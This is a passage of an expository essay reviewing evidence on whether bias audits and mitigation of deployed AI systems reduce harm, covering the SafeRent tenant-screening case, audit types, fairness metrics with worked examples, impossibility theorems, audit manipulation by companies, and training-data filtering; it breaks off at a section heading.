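# Do Bias Audits and Mitigation Reduce Real-World Harm from Deployed AI Systems?

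## What bias audits and mitigation do, and what counts as less harm

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's results or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men. In mitigation, developers or users change the system's training data, model, scores or outputs to shrink such a difference. Companies and public bodies apply both to systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment, hoping that fewer people will be wrongly refused, falsely accused or neglected. It is much harder to check whether fewer people were harmed than whether the difference shrank, and either can happen without the other.

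Mary Louis's rental application is an example of the decisions at issue. In the spring of 2021, Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, applied for a flat in Malden, Massachusetts, and got an email saying that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, the Associated Press reported in *Class Action Lawsuit on AI-Related Discrimination Reaches Final Settlement* (2024). The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), which gives the plaintiffs' side, the score was the sole reason for the refusal. It included debts unrelated to renting and did not account for a housing voucher worth nearly 70% of her rent. The property manager who showed her the flat had seen no reason she would have trouble getting it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The flat she eventually rented cost $200 more, Fortune (2024) reported.

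Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued, alleging that SafeRent's scores put Black and Hispanic applicants at an unlawful disadvantage, according to the summary that accompanies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of more than $2.2 million. SafeRent agreed to leave its score out of reports on applicants with vouchers, and to let a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs validate any new score. No court ruled on whether the old score discriminated, and the settlement terms don't show whether people in Louis's position now get flats more often.

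### Who does the audit

Audits differ first in the auditor's relationship to the company. In an *internal* (or first-party) audit, the company's own staff do the work. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, internal auditors have the best access to the system and the best chance of getting a fault fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found or whether anyone acted on it. In one exception, news came out in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

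In a *commissioned* (second-party) audit, a company hires an outside contractor to examine its system. The hiring-software vendors pymetrics and HireVue each commissioned one, but the two audits were quite different. The pymetrics auditors examined the company's code and ran it on deliberately biased data, while HireVue's auditor relied on documents and interviews. Pymetrics was later criticized for marketing the study as "third-party" when the company had funded it and its employees had co-written it. HireVue was criticized for misrepresenting the findings and requiring a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

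*Independent* (third-party) auditors have no contract with the company. In the best-known example, investigative journalists at ProPublica analyzed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI auditing* that outsiders typically struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation once they publish. Their classification is stricter than the usual one. They count every auditor under contract as internal, and they don't count an engineering team's tests of its own model as an audit.

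Auditors can test a system before release, during a limited rollout or after wide adoption, and the timing can affect what they find. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Groves (2024) warns that a system may show no discrimination in laboratory tests but still produce it in use, because of how people operate it.

### Where mitigation acts

An audit changes nothing in the system. Mitigation does, and developers can intervene at several points.

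Developers can start with the *training data*, the past cases from which the model learns. If those cases include few women who got the job, developers can give those women's records more weight, or repeat them, so that the model learns less of the imbalance. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists these methods, called reweighting and resampling, among the common ones.

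The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimises, normally some measure of prediction error. Developers can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, and training then trades some accuracy for a smaller gap. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes another version, in which a second model predicts a person's sex or race from the first model's predictions, and developers use this second model to train the first to score better on the fairness measures.

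After a model is trained, developers can still adjust its *scores and thresholds*. They can rescale the scores, or move the cut-off above which a person passes, for everybody or for one group. They can also change the *outputs*, for example by reordering a ranked list or blocking some of a chatbot's answers. Researchers usually call both kinds of change "post-processing". *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that researchers have added another category for large language models, "intra-processing", which covers changes to how a trained model generates its answers without retraining it.

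An organisation's choice among these methods depends on what it controls. A landlord who buys a score cannot change the training data and can at most move the cut-off. Corrections to a model's output need no retraining and work with any model, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that they often make the predictions worse. Programmers who have the choice seem to prefer changing the training data. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% did this and 17.2% adjusted the finished predictions.

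### What an audit measures

Most hiring audits begin with the *selection rate*, the share of a group's members who receive a favourable decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

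That figure is exactly at a well-known threshold. Under guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, a selection gap large enough to call for scrutiny. The guidelines were still in effect at the EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. With 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, and the tool would fall below the threshold.

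One applicant more or less should not carry that much weight, and so auditors also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The usual tool is the two-proportion z-test. It takes the difference between the two selection rates and divides it by the amount of variation that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p (1 − p) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of everyone together, in this case 90 out of 200, or 0.45. So

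z = 0.10 / √(0.45 × 0.55 × 0.02) ≈ 1.42.

The usual cut-off for statistical significance is a z of 1.96. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a value at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. It would produce a value at least as far from zero as 1.42 about 16% of the time, so the gap is not statistically significant. Doubling the applicants to 200 in each group, with the same rates, would leave the impact ratio at 0.8 but raise z to about 2.0, which is above the cut-off.

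The test's result therefore depends on how many people applied as well as on how the tool treats them. A tool that disadvantages a small group can go undetected because there is too little data. With 10,000 applicants in each group, however, selection rates of 50% and 48.5% give a z of about 2.1 even though the impact ratio is 0.97, a gap few people would call important. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. The guidelines leave more room for judgement. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

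Fan and Wang (2026) argue in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that a measured gap is an estimate and is not enough on its own to decide what to do. Some teams retrain a model in response to what is mostly sampling noise, while others dismiss a gap that is real and lasting. Fan and Wang propose choosing between four responses (mitigate, collect more data, monitor, do nothing) based on the strength of the evidence and the stakes. In their simulations, this reduced the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. Simulations are modest evidence, but the distinction between measuring a gap and deciding how to respond seems right.

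The EEOC may soon withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its plans projected a final withdrawal in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The statute behind the rule stays in force, so employers can still be sued over adverse impact.

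Selection rates have a more basic limit: they take no account of whether a decision was right. For that an auditor has to know how people would really have done, and then count the errors. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women in the example could do the job well, and that the tool sorted them like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
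| Able, and advanced | 40 | 30 |
| Able, but rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Not able, but advanced | 10 | 10 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |

The *false negative rate* is the share of able applicants whom the tool rejects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unable applicants whom it advances. Here, an able woman is twice as likely to be rejected as an able man, and the ratio of 0.8 does not show this. Which error causes harm depends on how the tool is used. In hiring, false negatives harm the able applicants who are rejected. In a system that predicts fraud or crime, "positive" means suspicion, so false positives harm the people wrongly flagged, as they did the defendants in ProPublica's analysis.

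*Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same real probability in every group. For example, among people who score 0.7, the predicted event occurs for about 70% of the women and about 70% of the men. These measures usually conflict with one another when groups differ in their base rate, the share of people for whom the event occurs.

These measures all compare groups, and a system can do well on them while being useless. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would, on average, advance half the men and half the women, with equal error rates and an impact ratio of 1.0, but would also reject half of the able applicants. Only *validation* exposes this kind of failure, by testing the system on the people and in the setting where it will be used and comparing its results with what actually happened to them. The American guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact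 as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain other conditions. If the selection process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to validate its parts. An employer whose numbers look equal therefore faces less official pressure to show that the tool works.

### From a measured gap to a changed outcome

Several steps separate an audit from a change in a person's life. Someone measures a gap, someone changes the system, the changed system leads to a different decision, and that decision leads to a different outcome, meaning what happens to the person.

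An audit of pymetrics' recommendations does not show which applicants were hired. Bommasani and colleagues describe a process in which applicants play online games and a model scores their play between 0 and 1. In their analysis, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a score below it as "do not recommend". The employer then decides whom to interview and hire. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, far too many for people to read, so a negative recommendation usually meant rejection. A positive one meant only that the applicant was still being considered.

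The process can fail at any of these steps. Developers need not act on what an audit finds, as Groves stresses, and New York City's audit law requires employers to publish the results but not to fix the tool. Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Even if the developer changes the system, its users may make the same decisions as before. SafeRent supplied a score and left the decision to the landlord, who could in principle have accepted Louis anyway, or could refuse the next applicant for some other reason despite a better score. A changed decision may also do little for the person, for example if a job applicant gets an interview but fails it. If each of the three steps (from measured gap to changed system, from changed system to changed decision, and from changed decision to changed outcome) independently succeeded half the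 time, one measured gap in eight would lead to a changed outcome.

Even an improved outcome does not prove that a correction reduced harm, because the outcome might have improved anyway. Suppose landlords refused 40% of voucher holders in the year before a tenant-screening score was corrected and 30% in the year after. The correction may have caused the drop, or landlords may have become less choosy because more flats stood empty that year. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened to the same applicants without the correction, using a comparison such as landlords in the same city who never used the score.

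Whether an audit or mitigation reduces harm can depend on the comparison. A corrected score may be better than the uncorrected one but worse than a careful person reviewing the file. If a landlord bought the score only because it had passed an audit, the fair comparison is with whatever the landlord did before. A smaller gap between groups can then coincide with more wrongful refusals overall.

No single kind of study covers all of this. Theorists can prove which fairness measures can be satisfied together, but they don't observe outcomes. Laboratory researchers measure the gap that remains after a model is changed. Experiments with users record their decisions but not what follows from them, and tests of commercial products show whether the version on sale has changed. Records of systems in use contain many real recommendations, but usually not what would have happened otherwise. Bommasani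 and colleagues add some limits specific to hiring: researchers who study a single employer cannot follow a rejected applicant to the next one, those who send out fictitious applications see the reply but not the algorithm behind it, and an audit of the tool alone does not cover results after deployment. Before-and-after studies can measure outcomes, but their reliability depends on the comparison they use. A case report can follow one person from score to outcome, as the reports on Louis do, but it cannot show how common such cases are.

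## What theory says about equalising a measure and reducing harm

When a developer equalises a measure, some people get a different decision, and they may be better or worse off. Theorists use proofs and simplified models to work out what must follow from a given choice of measure. Much of their work began with a dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica analysed.

### Why a useful score cannot satisfy every measure

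ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score from COMPAS. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. Both claims were true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to the groups' different base rates of reoffending. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

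In an invented example with a similar difference in base rates, a score has only two values, high and low. In both groups, 80% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do, so the score is calibrated. The base rate is 50% in group A and 38% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High score, reoffend | 40 | 24 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 10 | 6 |
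| Low score, reoffend | 10 | 14 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 40 | 56 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 6/62 ≈ 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 14/38 ≈ 37% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is twice as likely to get a high score as such a person in group B. More people in group A have high scores, so more of them have high scores wrongly, and these errors fall on a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova put the general relationship in one equation:

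FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-scoring people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates has to differ between them.

A developer could force both error rates in group B to 20%. A high score would then mean about a 71% chance of reoffending in group B and still 80% in group A. A judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

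Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of values. Their three conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it applies to a panel of human experts as well as to an algorithm.

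The consequence of a high score determines which of the conflicting measures matters for harm. Chouldechova worked out the case of a stricter penalty. If a high score adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average about 1.2 months more than their counterparts in group B (12 times the difference in false positive rates). If a high score leads to extra support instead, the 14 people in group B who reoffend after a low score miss out on it.

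The base rates in such data also reflect only recorded outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The mathematics holds for the recorded outcomes either way, but it cannot show how inaccurate the records are.

### When equal approval rates hurt the people they should help

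Error rates at least take account of whether a decision was right. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, went a step further and modelled what a decision does to the person afterwards. In their simulations, a borrower who repays a loan gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

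75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

The average change in a borrower's score is zero when p, the probability of repayment, is two thirds. A borrower with p = 0.8 gains 30 points on average, and one with p = 0.6 loses 15, even though that borrower will probably repay.

The bank has its own break-even point. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. If it loses ten times as much, p must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses people whose p is between two thirds and its cut-off, even though a loan would help them on average. Equal approval rates can do good by getting loans to these people.

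They can also go too far. Suppose the bank with the cut-off of 0.91 has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group and approves them in order of repayment probability. (The numbers in this table are invented, but the score changes are those of Liu and colleagues.)

| Applicants | p | Expected change per loan | Share approved so far | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 1.0 | +75 | 10% | +7.5 |
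| Next 20 | 0.8 | +30 | 30% | +13.5 |
| Next 30 | 0.6 | −15 | 60% | +9.0 |
| Last 40 | 0.4 | −60 | 100% | −15.0 |

Without any fairness rule, the bank approves the first ten. If a rule of equal approval rates raises the share approved to 30%, the group's average change in score is as high as it can be. Every loan after that lowers it. At 62.5% the average change is back at +7.5, the same as without the rule. At 75% it is zero, and above 75% the group ends up with a lower average score than if the bank had lent to nobody in it.

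Under an equal-rates rule, the rate depends largely on the other group. The bank picks the common rate that earns it the most in total, and a larger group counts for more in that total. If the disadvantaged group is small, the common rate will be close to the one that earns the most from the majority. If that rate is 80%, the rule harms the people it was meant to help.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. Equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repayment, but not when it lost ten times as much, because the bank then lent less to everyone. They also tested a rule that requires the bank to approve the same share of the applicants who would repay from each group. This rule did not lower the Black group's average score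 in either case, but they proved that in other circumstances it can make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

The credit scores are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The model also treats a refusal as harmless, and that assumption matters a lot. Suppose a refusal harms the applicant as much as losing 20 points, perhaps because they turn to a more expensive lender. A loan is then better for the applicant than a refusal when 225p − 150 is greater than −20, which means p above about 0.58, so the applicant with p = 0.6 should now get the loan. Liu and colleagues note that the model can include such harm, and that equal rates do better when the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay.

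As an alternative, they suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average gain directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the table, a bank with a high enough limit would stop at 30%. This approach needs a reasonable prediction of how a loan will affect the borrower, and an ordinary bias audit does not collect that information.

### Levelling down

A correction can also close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when nobody gains. Their example is a lung cancer prediction system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

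Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white patients will develop cancer, and that the system flags 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients. The developer first reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high risk. The system now finds 70 of the 100 cases among Black patients, but it also causes some unnecessary scans. Going further would cause more false alarms than the clinic can accept, so a gap of ten remains. The developer can still remove it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk until the system finds only 70 of their cases too. The system then misses ten more cases, and no Black patient benefits.

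Common methods lead to this, though no developer would set out to do it. They typically look for the most accurate model whose gap between groups is small enough. Changing the model's answer in borderline cases loses little accuracy, because the model is close to guessing in those cases. The methods therefore lose the least accuracy by changing borderline cases in both groups, upwards in the worse-off group and downwards in the better-off one. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would lose more accuracy, because it would mean changing cases about which the model is more confident.

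If the developer reports only the difference between the groups, the result looks like a complete success. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. They concede that their results do not show whether the loss was avoidable, and that current reporting habits make it hard to tell how common levelling down is. They also cite a worse result from an earlier computer vision study by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate of every group.

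The levelling-down objection is much stronger for medicine than for hiring. If an employer has 20 jobs to fill, advancing fewer men leaves room for more women. Whether or not that is fair, somebody gains, so it is not levelling down. In medicine, missing one patient's cancer gives nobody else a comparable benefit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as a remedy. A hospital could require the system to detect at least 70% of cancers in every group, which in the example would leave the rate for white patients at 80%. This protects each group as a whole, but not necessarily the smaller groups within it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, found cases where constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

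### Fair parts in an unfair whole

The cases so far involve one system making one decision. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines what happens when several fair systems interact. It mostly uses *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances.

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose a woman and a man are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 50% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for the woman's attention 80% of the time and for the man's 20% of the time, and outbids the employer whenever both bid. The woman sees the job advertisement only if the employer bids and the seller does not, so her chance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The man's is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The employer has treated them identically, and the seller has acted fairly by its own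 standard if the two really differ in how likely they are to buy. An auditor who examined either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that changing the rule for settling competing bids does not remove the problem in general. For any such rule and any two tasks that distinguish between people at all, some fair bidding systems become unfair when combined. Their solution is to draw lots between the advertisers before either one considers the person. With even odds, the woman and the man would each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. A platform might not like this, because the slot would stay empty whenever the advertiser that won the draw didn't want it.

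Hiring raises similar problems. A company may assess each candidate fairly but stop at the first good one, and people with friends at the company hear about the job sooner and apply first. An employer may have equal selection rates for men and women, and for each race, while rejecting mothers of one race more often than anyone else. Combination can also work the other way, with seemingly unfair parts adding up to a fair system. A test of one component therefore can't clear the whole process or condemn it. (Adding up results from separate employers can mislead too, since gaps in opposite directions cancel.)

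### Corrections that outlive their population

A developer fits a correction to a particular set of people. If the people change, the same correction can produce a different result.

*How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders) describes a fictional company with a reputation for not hiring women, so only very strong female candidates apply. The company then encourages equal acceptance rates, and a model trained on its decisions learns to demand more of women than of men. The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0.

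Now suppose the reputation improves, and women with ordinary qualifications begin to apply. If the model passes men who score at least 60 on a test of ability and women who score at least 80, it will reject a woman with 70 and advance a man with the same score. Her rejection would have been just as unfair a year earlier, but the audit missed the problem because few women like her were applying. The gap in selection rates appears only when the applicants change. To catch this sooner, Galdon Clavell and colleagues compare the training data with the data from actual use and with the local population. The comparison is sensible, though two of them work for Eticas.ai, which sells audits of this kind.

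Decisions can also change the population. In Liu and colleagues' model, the loans a bank makes this year shift the credit scores it will use next year. A bank that equalises approval rates now may therefore face a wider gap between the groups later, and need a larger correction to equalise the rates again.

### Possible harms and likely ones

Most of these theorems show that a harmful case exists or give the conditions for one, so a practitioner could accept all of the results and still not know how often the problem occurs. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they did not set out to analyze which measures particular applications violate.

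The impossibility results apply whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three fairness conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. But *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that if a small margin of error is acceptable, there are often large sets of models that satisfy three fairness constraints at once, and supports this with experiments on five real datasets.

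This is compatible with the theorems. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) had already shown that the conflict weakens gradually as the conditions loosen, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower limit. The departures from calibration and from equal average scores, suitably weighted, must add up to at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. In the reoffending example, the base rates differ by 0.12 and the score is off by 0.32 on average, so the limit is about 0.04. With the same average error and base rates 50 points apart, it would be 0.16. A score could therefore conceivably come close to meeting all the conditions when the groups have similar base rates, but the limit doesn't guarantee that anyone can build one, and the gaps in the example are much larger than the limit.

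*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows another way to reconcile calibration with equal error rates, which is to require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decision based on it to have equal error rates. But by Chouldechova's equation, if base rates differ and error rates are equal, a "yes" will be more reliable in one group than in the other.

A smaller gap also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that there are usually many different models that predict about equally well. They argue that when one of these models has an adverse impact, another almost always performs as well and discriminates less.

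I think the reply succeeds against the broad claim that equalising a measure is pointless.

Several of the harms come from a poor choice of measure. An auditor who reports each group's detection rate separately will see levelling down, and one who follows applicants through the whole process will see the effect of competing advertisers. But this argument also gives no estimate of how often corrections help, because the five datasets do not record what later happened to anyone. It also depends on the auditor seeing how the system really behaves.

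### How a system can look fairer than it is

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed that a company could justify an unfair model's decisions with simple explanatory rules that match most of those decisions but look considerably fairer than the model.

A company could also publish a deliberately misleading sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that outsiders would find this difficult to detect. A company could also compute many fairness measures and report only the flattering ones. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which scientists run many analyses and publish those that worked. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose to counter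 it with a "multiverse analysis", which reports the results under many reasonable design choices.

Developers can fool themselves in a similar way. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes discrimination-hacking, where a developer tries many models and keeps the one that looks fairest on the test data. In the hiring example, with selection rates of 50% and 40% among 100 men and 100 women, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 7 percentage points. If a developer tested 20 models that all had a true gap of 10 points, each on a fresh sample of that size, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one would show a gap below 2 points. Testing them all on the same people would make the results more alike and the effect smaller. The developer would pick that model in good faith, and the gap would return in use. Developers can still search through many models, which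 is also how they find less discriminatory ones, but they need to test the chosen model again on people who played no part in the choice.

The most direct way to manipulate an audit is to give the auditor different answers from those users get. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers a company would need to change. In an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each group, each changed answer moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point, so two are enough to hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by one point. If the auditor secretly knew the true answers to 20 of the cases, the chance of catching the company would be about 10%.

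There is some evidence that companies behave differently under scrutiny. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches of its public ad library and repeatedly ran the same searches to delete scam ads before the regulators saw them. This is a single case, and it concerned fraud rather than bias. The other work on manipulation is mainly proofs and simulations, which show that cheating would be easy but not that it is common.

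Researchers have been working on audits that resist manipulation since at least 2022. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved that if a company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset can therefore be deceived, so they recommend a private one with known correct answers. The 2026 protocol of Godinot and colleagues instead requires the company to answer a much larger set of cases and uses encryption to hide which ones the auditor will use. To hide the same fairness gap, the company has to falsify many more answers, so it is more likely to be caught.

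Other researchers want to replace trust with *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that produced such a proof of fairness for a 47-million-parameter model in 343 seconds. The guarantee depends on its assumptions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines where those fail and aims to design a certificate that a model can obtain only if it has the certified property. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) deals with an auditor who colludes with the company. Most of this work ignores that risk, though it is easy to imagine when a company commissions its own audit.

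These methods make it harder to lie about a measure without making it a better indicator of harm. For example, an employer who tosses a coin for each applicant could obtain a valid proof of equal selection rates.

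## Experiments on filtering training data

Developers of language and image models often remove pornography, slurs and other offensive material from the web pages and pictures used for training, hoping that the model will produce less of it. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out "not safe for work" content and personal data, followed by separate safety training. Experiments can test whether such filtering works.

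### How a filter works

A filter scores every document or image and removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest kind is a word list. C4, a widely used collection of web text, excludes every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Because the filter ignored context, it could remove a page of sex education as well as pornography.

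The other common kind of filter is a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely an item is to be offensive. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company built classifiers for violent and sexual images when it trained the image generator DALL·E 2. Staff defined the categories and collected a few hundred examples of images that did and did not belong in each. People then labelled more of the images the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, to reduce false alarms. OpenAI also looked for images the classifier was missing by searching for ones similar to those it had wrongly passed. The company then ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of images and deleted every image that scored above a threshold.

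OpenAI chose a filter threshold that would let through very few images that broke the rules, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove something it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break any rule.

Such mistakes can affect one group more than another. In this invented example, 5% of the photographs of each sex are explicit and the filter removes them all, but it also wrongly removes 12% of the harmless photographs of women and 6% of those of men.

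| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Explicit, removed | 200 | 300 |
| Harmless, removed by mistake | 456 | 342 |
| Kept | 3,344 | 5,358 |
| Share of the data before | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the data after | 38.4% | 61.6% |

That is a small change, but web data often goes through several filters. Three filters with the same gap, each making fresh mistakes, would bring the women's share down to about 35%. A strict filter can do this in one step, because the balance depends on the ratio between the shares kept:

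women : men after = (women : men before) × (share of women's photographs kept) / (share of men's kept)

If a filter kept 24% of the women's photographs and 30% of the men's, also a gap of six points, the women's share would fall to 34.8%.

A filter that made no mistakes could change the balance too, if more of the women's photographs really were explicit.

### Whose text and images filters remove

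In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list, using software to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because the software was trained on tweets, and they describe a page's language rather than its author.

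Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. Based on the removal rates, the share was about 0.11% before the word list was applied. The list cut the share by more than a third, but most of the scarcity came from the original web scrape and earlier cleaning, so dropping the list would not have fixed it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in newer open collections.

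The number of mistaken removals is less clear. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. They also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to catch.

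Later audits found a similar mixture. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions C4's list and the other offensive-content filters removed, so real sexual content probably explains part of the gap. The classifiers removed less than 1% of each group's mentions. They also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most recent developers don't release their filters, so outsiders can't run the same test on those filters.

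*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the same word list, which flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people against 48.5% for cisgender people. But the study counted only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the rates for web text in general must be lower. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read, though the sample deliberately contained many cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

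Filters that don't target offensive material can also reduce a group's share of a dataset. Many makers of captioned image collections use CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption fits its picture. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the best-scoring 30%, as the makers of such datasets do. They then examined a sample of pictures showing one face. The filter kept 24.9% of the pictures that software labelled female (608 of 2,444) and 27.6% of those labelled male (847 of 3,070), so the female share fell from 44.3% to 41.8%. With a different labelling tool, pictures of men outnumbered those of women by 42% before the filter and 64% after it.

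Captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities also passed less often, as did pictures from non-Western websites. But pictures labelled Black passed more often than those labelled white, and those labelled Asian passed least often. These racial labels are all guesses based on faces, and Hong and colleagues stress that the differences may come from how the websites write captions rather than from how CLIP scores pictures of different people.

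The audits measured representation in the data. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on this data to work poorly for the people it leaves out, but they did not train any to check. Testing this requires comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data.

### Reweighting what the filter leaves

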